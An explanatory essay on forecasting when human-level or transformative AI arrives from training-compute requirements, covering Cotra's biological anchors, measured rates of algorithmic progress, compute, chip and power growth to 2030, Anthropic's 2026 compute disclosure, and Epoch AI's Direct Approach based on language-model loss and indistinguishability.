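# Estimating When Human-Level AI Arrives from the Compute It Needs: Models after Biological Anchors

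## How compute-based forecasts turn a training requirement into a date

Compute-based forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will match people at most kinds of work. The forecaster works out how much computation it would take to train such a system, then finds the year when some developer will be able to buy that much. The idea is older than today's AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in operations per second, and in 1988 he expected human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made similar comparisons around 2000 and both arrived at the late 2020s. Later forecasters still compare the compute needed with the compute available. They disagree mainly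 about how to estimate the amount needed, and several no longer use the brain at all.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them example by example until the network does its task well. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 at about 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 two years later. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip (or a brain) performs each second.

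Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual reasons for basing forecasts on compute. Many of the methods behind modern systems are decades old and beat their rivals only once researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Compute is also easy to measure, which makes it easier to project than the quality of data or ideas. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, add some confidence that more compute will keep improving models.

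Counting FLOP alone leaves out improvements in methods, though. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the score of the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP. Forecasters call such gains algorithmic progress. They define effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the gain since a fixed reference year, so on this task one FLOP in 2019 counts as about 44 in 2012. The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the task researchers use to measure it.

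The compute requirement is the effective compute that a forecaster thinks it would take to train AI that reaches a stated milestone. The figure means little without a reference year, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods. Two forecasters who agree can therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 27 because they use different reference years.

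### The shared identity

Nearly all these forecasts rest on one multiplication:

effective compute of the largest run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A compute-based forecast dates the arrival of AI to the first year when A × I × F > T, as Epoch AI writes the condition in its 2023 interactive model. Here A is the algorithmic gain, I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the FLOP that a dollar buys and T is the training requirement.

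Epoch AI calculates F, the FLOP that a dollar buys, by multiplying the speed of a top chip by its useful life and dividing by a price of $5,000. The useful life depends on how fast chips improve. If they improve 30% a year, the owner replaces a chip after three years, and if improvement stopped, the chip would stay in service for twelve. For 2023, F is about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI guessed that the largest training run of that year cost $61 million, which would have bought roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

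Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms. Effective compute then has to grow 10,000-fold. Suppose also that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.5, FLOP per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which is close to the rates of the early 2020s. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 a year, so the gap closes in log(10,000) / log(10.5), or about 4 years. Without algorithmic progress, the growth factor drops to 3.5 a year and the gap takes a little over 7 years to close.

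The two cases differ in cost even more than in time. In the four-year case, the run that meets the 10^30 FLOP requirement uses only about 1.4 × 10^28 physical FLOP, because better algorithms supply the remaining factor of 74. If a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP at the start, the price of the largest run rises from $250 million to about $9 billion. In the seven-year case, the developer has to pay for all 10^30 FLOP, and the price reaches about $210 billion.

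Because growth compounds, an error in the estimated training requirement shifts the forecast date by less than its size suggests. If the true requirement in the example were 10^35, a hundred thousand times higher, the wait would be just under 9 years. Errors in the growth rates matter more because they compound every year.

Real forecasts also cap spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI lets spending on a single run level off somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In 2023 that was about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The low end would rule out the seven-year case's $210 billion run, while the four-year case would stay below it. Epoch AI took its cap on algorithmic gains from a poll of its own staff. Because all these quantities are uncertain, Epoch AI draws each one at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times, and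 counts the share of draws in which A × I × F exceeds T by a given year. This gives a probability for each year, and the single date that people quote is usually the median.

Passing the threshold shows only that the compute is affordable. Someone still needs the data and the training set-up, and has to decide to train the system.

### The 2020 report on biological anchors

Most later forecasts respond to one by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six biological estimates, or anchors, of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI). One covers the whole of evolution. The nervous systems of all the animals alive at one time perform perhaps 10^25 FLOP per second, and about 10^16 seconds have passed since neurons appeared, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. Another takes a single brain running at 10^15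 FLOP per second from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP, and raises the figure roughly a thousandfold, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Three more assume a neural network that runs at about the speed of the brain and extrapolate how much data it would need. The last assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra weighted the six, reserved 10% for the chance that all of them were too low, and combined the result with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describe two complaints that prompted others to look for alternatives. Cotra's requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and forecasts of this type usually predict only human-level AI, with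 no intermediate milestones to check.

The wide spread among the anchors is a fair complaint, but it may have little effect on the median because, as Alexander points out, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, barely changes the central estimate. The spread still makes the forecast hard to use, since 20 orders of magnitude correspond to about 36 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander attributes to Cotra.

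The complaint about testing seems to me the more serious one for the training requirement, but it does not apply to the rest of the calculation.

Anyone can check a forecast's growth rates against the record each year. Cotra's forecast went wrong in these rates. According to Alexander, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. The training requirement is harder to check, because a requirement of 10^35 FLOP implies very little about what a model trained on 10^26 FLOP should be able to do. Hardly any result before human-level AI arrives can therefore count for or against it.

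### Which event the date refers to

Forecasters attach these dates to different events. The most common and most loosely defined is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra meant a single model that would have that effect once people put many copies of it to work. In Epoch AI's interactive model, transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute passes the requirement. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from 2023, instead dates it to the first year in which gross world product or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive.

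One finished training run is not enough to make an economy grow by 30% in a year. Firms also have to adopt the system, and chipmakers have to make the chips to run it, in factories that take around three years to build. The interactive model has a median of 2029, while the essay gives a median of 2045 for the economic test. The difference in definition explains only part of the sixteen-year gap, because the essay's date also allows for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model is wrong.

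Full automation of cognitive tasks is a stricter milestone in one way, since AI must be able to do every mental task that people do for a living. Its definition doesn't include economic growth, however, and full automation and growth could come in either order. A collection of narrow programs might transform the economy while still being unable to do some jobs.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project treats choosing which experiments to run, and nearly everything outside AI research, as separate skills. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow an Automated Coder within three years, leaving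 a 40% chance of a longer wait. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2030 may therefore agree with one who expects transformative AI in 2040.

### Alternatives to the biological anchors

Most of the later models keep the identity and change one or two of its terms. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach bases the compute requirement on language models instead of the brain. It extrapolates their prediction error to the compute at which an expert could no longer reliably tell AI text from human text. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has two thresholds, one for automating 20% of tasks and a higher one for automating all of them. Between the two, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, the returns from automated work pay for more compute, so spending no longer follows a fixed trend. The AI Futures Project sets its requirement by extrapolating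 the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them.

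## The growth of frontier training runs and how it is projected

Spending per run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency are hard to measure from outside AI companies. The companies rarely publish what a training run cost or how much compute it took, and researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from test scores.

### Spending per run and FLOP per dollar

Researchers know the compute of the largest training runs better than they know either of its factors, spending and FLOP per dollar. That compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year, as in the example above, spending per run must have grown by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 a year, somewhat faster than the 2.5 in the example. If hardware improves by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the factor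 for spending is 3.1 to 3.8. Because these spending rates are deduced from the compute trend, overestimating hardware improvement means underestimating spending growth, and vice versa.

Estimating the cost of a single run takes more assumptions. Epoch AI divides the run's FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rental price. A chip's actual speed is its peak speed times its utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in training. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take between 80 million and 190 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, it would cost between $160 million and $375 million.

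Doubt about utilisation therefore more than doubles the range even if the FLOP count is correct, and the FLOP count can be much more uncertain. Some observers credit xAI, and no other company, with a run of 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls the claim dubious, since other estimates put the run closer to 10^26.

Figures for whole companies are firmer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. But these totals include experiments and serving customers, so a lab's total can quadruple in a year while spending on its largest run stays flat.

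### Algorithmic efficiency from models of equal capability

Hernandez and Brown could compare models of equal capability on a single image-recognition test, and their 44-fold efficiency gain equals about 1.7-fold a year. Language models improve too quickly for one test to compare them over several years. A benchmark that distinguishes two models from 2020 is useless by 2025, because every new model gets nearly full marks.

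Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by building a common scale first. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that never sat the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about the same.

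The next step separates compute from algorithms. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the capability gained from each proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe, and three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, met that condition. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b is whatever capability the compute does not explain. Among models at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

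The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so small changes in it can change the estimate a lot. The first two Llama generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. They also tried following the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, which gave about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both versions assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, but, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses, many innovations help only in large runs.

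Earlier models took their rate of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, from computer vision. Sixfold is 0.78 orders of magnitude, nearly twice as fast in logarithmic terms. Some of the difference probably comes from what the tests measure. On the benchmark scale, gains from reasoning models count as algorithmic progress. These models, which OpenAI began releasing in late 2024, get extra training to work through a problem before answering. Image classifiers had no comparable source of improvement. The data from Ho and colleagues do not rule out the 2.5-fold rate, which lies well inside their reported range.

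The sixfold figure fits the compute trend. At 4.5-fold growth a year, extra compute contributes 0.168 × ln(4.5), or 0.25, of the yearly 0.55 units of progress. Algorithms contribute the other 0.30, a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates their share at perhaps 60% to 80%.

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster still. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that it dropped about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. This is the cost of using a model, and it falls for reasons besides better training, such as cheaper chips. A forecaster who used 13 as the algorithmic rate in the identity would therefore count some of the hardware gain twice.

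### Multiplying the rates forward to 2030

*AI in 2030* extends the compute trend to project that the largest training run of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. That is equivalent to fourfold growth each year for five years, the low end of the historical range. The 2030 run would use 10^29 FLOP if the largest run of 2025 used 10^26, or 10^30 if the higher estimate for xAI is right.

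The choice of algorithmic rate makes an enormous difference to effective compute.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Gain over five years | Growth in effective compute, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Low end, Ho and colleagues | 1× | 10^3 |
| 2.5× | Computer vision | 100× | 10^5 |
| 6× | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues | 7,800× | 8 × 10^6 |
| 9× | Models with the best algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 59,000× | 6 × 10^7 |
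| 50× | High end, Ho and colleagues | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^11 |

The projected dates vary much less than the table suggests. If the required compute is 100,000 times that of the largest run of 2025, effective compute reaches it in 5 years at the computer-vision rate and 3.6 years at the sixfold rate. Even the extreme rates, which are unlikely to last five years, give 8.3 and 2.2 years.

*AI in 2030* estimates that the growth in physical compute would require about $200 billion of chips to train a 2030 model, close to 1% of current annual US output. Only a few billion dollars of that would count toward the cost of a single model, because the same chips would also train and run other models. According to the study, revenue could justify the spending if AI companies kept tripling their sales each year.

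OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that their combined annual revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter, against a projection of $155.1 billion, and expects over $1 trillion in 2027. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

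It could still become one before 2030. Three more years of tripling would take the two companies' revenue to about $2.8 trillion. Either revenue growth slows before then, or AI will already be having something like the economic effect that the forecasts are meant to date.

The supply of chips looks like a tighter constraint. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. *AI in 2030* projects that this capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, about half the annual growth factor of training compute. The largest run's share would then nearly double each year and reach roughly 70% after five years. In the more recent *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share would reach only about 12% over the same period.

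But that average includes a surge in 2023. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of new computing power have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, and the share would then be near 50%. Longer runs would lower all these shares, since a developer who trains for twice as long needs half the chips.

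Chip supply has not yet held back the leading labs because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. They can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, but Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as total production. They also need chips to serve customers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

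Computing capacity at a single site is not growing fast enough either. The record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would give about 380-fold growth over five years. To reach 1,000-fold, developers would have to train for longer or spread a run over several sites. *AI in 2030* projects that large workloads will be spread over several sites, partly to reduce the power needed at each one.

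A training run on the 2030 scale would need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. The study projects that power use at the frontier will grow about 2.1-fold a year. It puts the likely share of world electricity used by AI data centres in 2030 at 1.2%, but elsewhere allows for more than 2%. The leading labs were already near the gigawatt scale at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. That many H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would draw 0.7 to 1.75 gigawatts before cooling, although Google's own chips may need less. The 2030 projection is for a single run, whereas these chips handled all of the lab's work.

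*AI in 2030* treats data as a less serious constraint. Training sets grew 2.7-fold a year, and good human-written text may run short before 2030, but developers can add images and video, or use compute to generate synthetic data for reasoning training. The paper finds no single compelling argument that scaling must stop before 2030. It gives more weight to the risk of a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power. Automated research could instead speed up the growth. Voluntary restraint has been small so far. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and at 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks.

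Multiplying the rates also wrongly treats them as independent. Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling research compute alone would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.37. If investment stalled, training runs would stop growing and algorithms would improve more slowly, so changing only the spending term would understate the effect on the forecast date.

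### Anthropic's disclosure and the outside estimates

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026, reports the company's pretraining losses and gives rare direct evidence of its training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

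Kaplan attributes recent gains mostly to algorithmic progress. He added that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

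At the illustrative prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than 1% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. Growth in a lab's total spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of its training runs.

Anthropic had hinted at this in March 2025. In a note to the writer Ethan Mollick that Willison (2025) republished, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that cost suggests a training run near 10^25 FLOP. Growth from there to just under 10^26 by late 2026 would be up to about 3.7-fold a year. The disclosure therefore lowers the outside estimates, but it does not show that runs have stopped growing.

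It also doesn't account for the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from chip and price data, made this point on the forum LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. "Most" is compatible with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.

Nesov revised his own estimates. He had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of training, and now guesses about 25,000 chips' worth. Part of the difficulty is that the FLOP count depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 4.4 times as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so someone who estimates the hardware correctly can still get the FLOP wrong. For the frontier model that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027, he cut his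 guess from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit to 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the delayed model would still take five times as much.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their data. Estimates for OpenAI, Google and xAI could therefore be more accurate than those for Anthropic.

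A shared bias in the estimates of past training runs most directly affects forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's 80% intervals for similar projections allow for uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among models, but not for a shared bias in the estimates of past runs.

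Errors in estimates of training compute have a subtler effect on arrival dates. Ho and colleagues measure algorithmic progress as the part of a capability gain that compute does not explain. Suppose the compute estimates in such a data set are three times too high for the newest models but correct for models from two years earlier. Growth in physical compute is then overstated by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and algorithmic progress is understated by the same factor, so a measured algorithmic gain of sixfold a year should be about tenfold. The two errors cancel, so the growth of effective compute does not change.

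The projection changes once physical compute hits a limit. Smaller runs need less money, power and chips, so the bottlenecks in *AI in 2030* would limit training later than the study implies. The forecast then depends more on continued algorithmic progress, a factor with a measured range of 1 to 50.

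## The Direct Approach: from prediction error to indistinguishable text

Growth rates give a date only if the forecaster also knows how much effective compute is enough. In the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu derive that amount from the prediction error of language models. They reason that a model must be about as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. A language model's prediction error measures how far its text is from human text, and that distance determines how much a judge has to read to notice a difference. Scaling laws then predict how much compute is needed to reduce the distance to any chosen level.

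### Indistinguishability and competence

The idea that indistinguishability implies competence is older than language models. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Barnett and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to any task. If a model's work were worse than an expert's in some way that mattered, a good enough judge could use the flaw to identify the model. So if even a very good judge can't tell the model from the expert, the model's work has no such flaw.

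The Direct Approach measures how hard it is to distinguish a model's text from a human expert's by k-performance, the number of tokens a judge must read, on average, to tell them apart. Outside language, the unit can be different, such as a move in chess. The Direct Approach gives the example of a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the grandmaster would rarely identify the program within one game, and it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

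Being indistinguishable from a human is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program, for example, can play so much better than people do that a judge easily recognises it as a program.

### Prediction error and KL divergence

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 1.94 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Developers still use loss to track progress, and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they should adopt it as a common measure.

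Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writers are not fully predictable. Information theory splits the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + KL(human ‖ model)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the extra error that comes from the model's probabilities being wrong. If people use token x with probability p(x) and the model expects it with probability q(x), then

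KL(human ‖ model) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose a writer chooses between "big" and "large" with equal probability, while a model gives "big" 60% and "large" 40%. The entropy of the writer's choice is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The model's loss is 0.714, so the divergence is 0.020. More training can reduce only the divergence.

### How much text a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu start with an ideal judge who knows the human and model probabilities for each token. If a token is twice as likely under the human probabilities as under the model's, reading it doubles the odds that a human wrote the text. These updates add up on a logarithmic scale, and when a human wrote the text, each token adds KL(human ‖ model) to the log odds on average.

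The judge starts at even odds and stops on becoming confident, to some level g, that either a human or the model is the author. At that point the log odds are ln(g / (1 − g)) in one direction or the other. The judge is right with probability g and wrong with probability 1 − g, so the average evidence in favour of the truth is (2g − 1) × ln(g / (1 − g)). Dividing by the evidence per token gives the length of text:

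expected tokens = (2g − 1) × ln(g / (1 − g)) / KL

At 90% confidence, the numerator is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. The judge in the "big" and "large" example would need 1.76 / 0.020, or about 86 choices, to identify the model. If the divergence halves, the judge needs twice as much text.

Tokens depend on the ones before them, so to derive the formula, Barnett and Besiroglu make the simplifying assumption that language is stationary and ergodic, which means its statistics don't drift and one long enough sample contains all its patterns. They also assume that the judge's confidence is exactly at the threshold when the judge stops.

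Loss measures how fast a judge gathers evidence when reading human text. When the judge reads the model's own text, evidence builds up at the rate KL(model ‖ human), which training doesn't measure. The two rates are almost equal if the model's probabilities are close to the human ones everywhere. But a model that occasionally writes something no person would write can have a low loss and still be easy to identify.

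### The slowdown factor

No human reader is an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical judge. They offer two pictures of it. A human might notice every clue but shift their odds by only a fraction of what the clue is worth, or might notice only a fraction of the clues and weigh those correctly. On average both lead to the same multiplier:

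k-performance = slowdown × (2g − 1) × ln(g / (1 − g)) / KL

Nobody had measured the factor for expert readers, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. Their answers gave a median of 53.1, with a 15% chance that the factor is below 9.84 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. At the median estimate, a judge uses less than 2% of the available evidence.

Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that would replace the poll. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would reward speed and good calibration, then divide the average stopping point by the ideal judge's. The experiment would also check whether this ratio is constant across models, as the method assumes.

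Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts that a single multiplier can describe how human judges fall short. A judge who always updated too slowly could notice the habit and correct for it. He thinks human judges also sometimes update in the wrong direction, reading a clue as a sign of a human when it points to a machine. In that case, extra text would not reliably make up for the judge's weakness.

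### What compute buys

The link to compute comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The term with N is the error due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error due to limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

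Barnett and Besiroglu read E as the entropy of human text. The other two terms, the reducible loss, then equal the KL divergence.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Running the model forward costs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out the adjustments costs twice as much again. Total compute is therefore C = 6ND, and for any C there is a best way to divide it between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues derive it as

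N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (C/6)^(α/(α+β)) / G, with G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

When these are substituted into the loss formula, both error terms shrink at the same rate, in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above, the exponent is −0.154. Ten times more compute reduces the divergence by only 30%, and reducing it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 10^6.5, times more compute. Because the text a judge needs is inversely proportional to the divergence, fooling the same judge over ten times as much text takes about 3 million times as much training compute.

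Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule for dividing compute by using it to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same amount of compute as the earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

### A worked example

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its reducible loss is the sum of a size term, 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083, and a data term, 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163. The total is 0.247 nats above the floor of 1.69.

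An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens (1.76 / 0.247) to identify Chinchilla's text with 90% confidence. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380 tokens, or roughly 280 words.

Epoch AI based its target on the length of a scientific paper because it considers automated science the most likely way for software to transform the economy. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages, which is 5,600 tokens at 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token. A human judge who needs 5,600 tokens corresponds to an ideal judge who needs 5,600 / 53, or about 106. The divergence must then be 1.76 / 106, or 0.0166 nats per token, about one-fifteenth of Chinchilla's.

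Raising 14.8, the unrounded ratio, to the power 6.5 gives a factor of about 4 × 10^7. Multiplying this by Chinchilla's compute gives 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP. Chinchilla's split between model size and data was slightly off the optimum that these constants imply, and using the optimal split lowers the estimate to 2.1 × 10^31 FLOP. The model would then have about 83 trillion parameters and be trained on 42 quadrillion tokens, some 30,000 times as many as Chinchilla. These figures assume the training methods of 2022.

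The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured, since the steep exponent applies to them too. With everything else fixed, a slowdown factor of 9.84 raises the requirement to 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP, and a factor of 290 lowers it to 3 × 10^26. Those two factors bound the middle 70% of a staff poll, and the resulting requirements differ by more than nine orders of magnitude. The confidence threshold also matters. A judge who waits for 99% confidence instead of 90% reads about 2.6 times as much before deciding, so a less accurate model can go undetected for the length of a paper, and the requirement falls about 450-fold.

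By comparison, an apparent misprint in one of the constants hardly matters. Epoch AI's description of its interactive model lists A = 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. The 306 is probably a typing error, because *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 walk-through by Convergence Analysis, a research group that reran Epoch AI's code, lists 406 for the original constants. Using 306 would lower the requirement by a factor of 2.3, to 9 × 10^30 FLOP.

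### Why the estimate is a soft upper bound

A forecaster who accepts every step of the argument gets an estimate of how much compute would be enough, but less might do. AI could change science without writing papers that resemble human ones, or transform the economy by some other route. Developers might also find a way to teach reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to copy human text ever more exactly. Such gains have been large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated in November 2026 that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, still rose about half as fast among models with the same base-model loss as among the best openly downloadable models.

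The bound is soft because it holds only for the assumed inputs. If the true slowdown factor is 10, the worked example's 2 × 10^31 FLOP is not an upper bound.

Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, provided that today's type of language model remains the dominant approach. To allow for the excess, it multiplies the bound's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured on a logarithmic scale, by five-sevenths. In the worked example, this lowers 10^31.3 to 10^29.5, or about 60-fold. The fraction is a judgement, and applying it turns a forecast of an upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. Sempere would rather have kept the original meaning explicit. He describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, conditional on scaling laws continuing and the simplifying assumptions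 doing little harm.

### The published dates

Epoch AI put the requirement into its interactive model, after allowing for runs of about 10^25 FLOP not having produced transformative AI. The median arrival year was 2029. The probability of arrival was 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050, 90% by 2084, and 91% by 2100.

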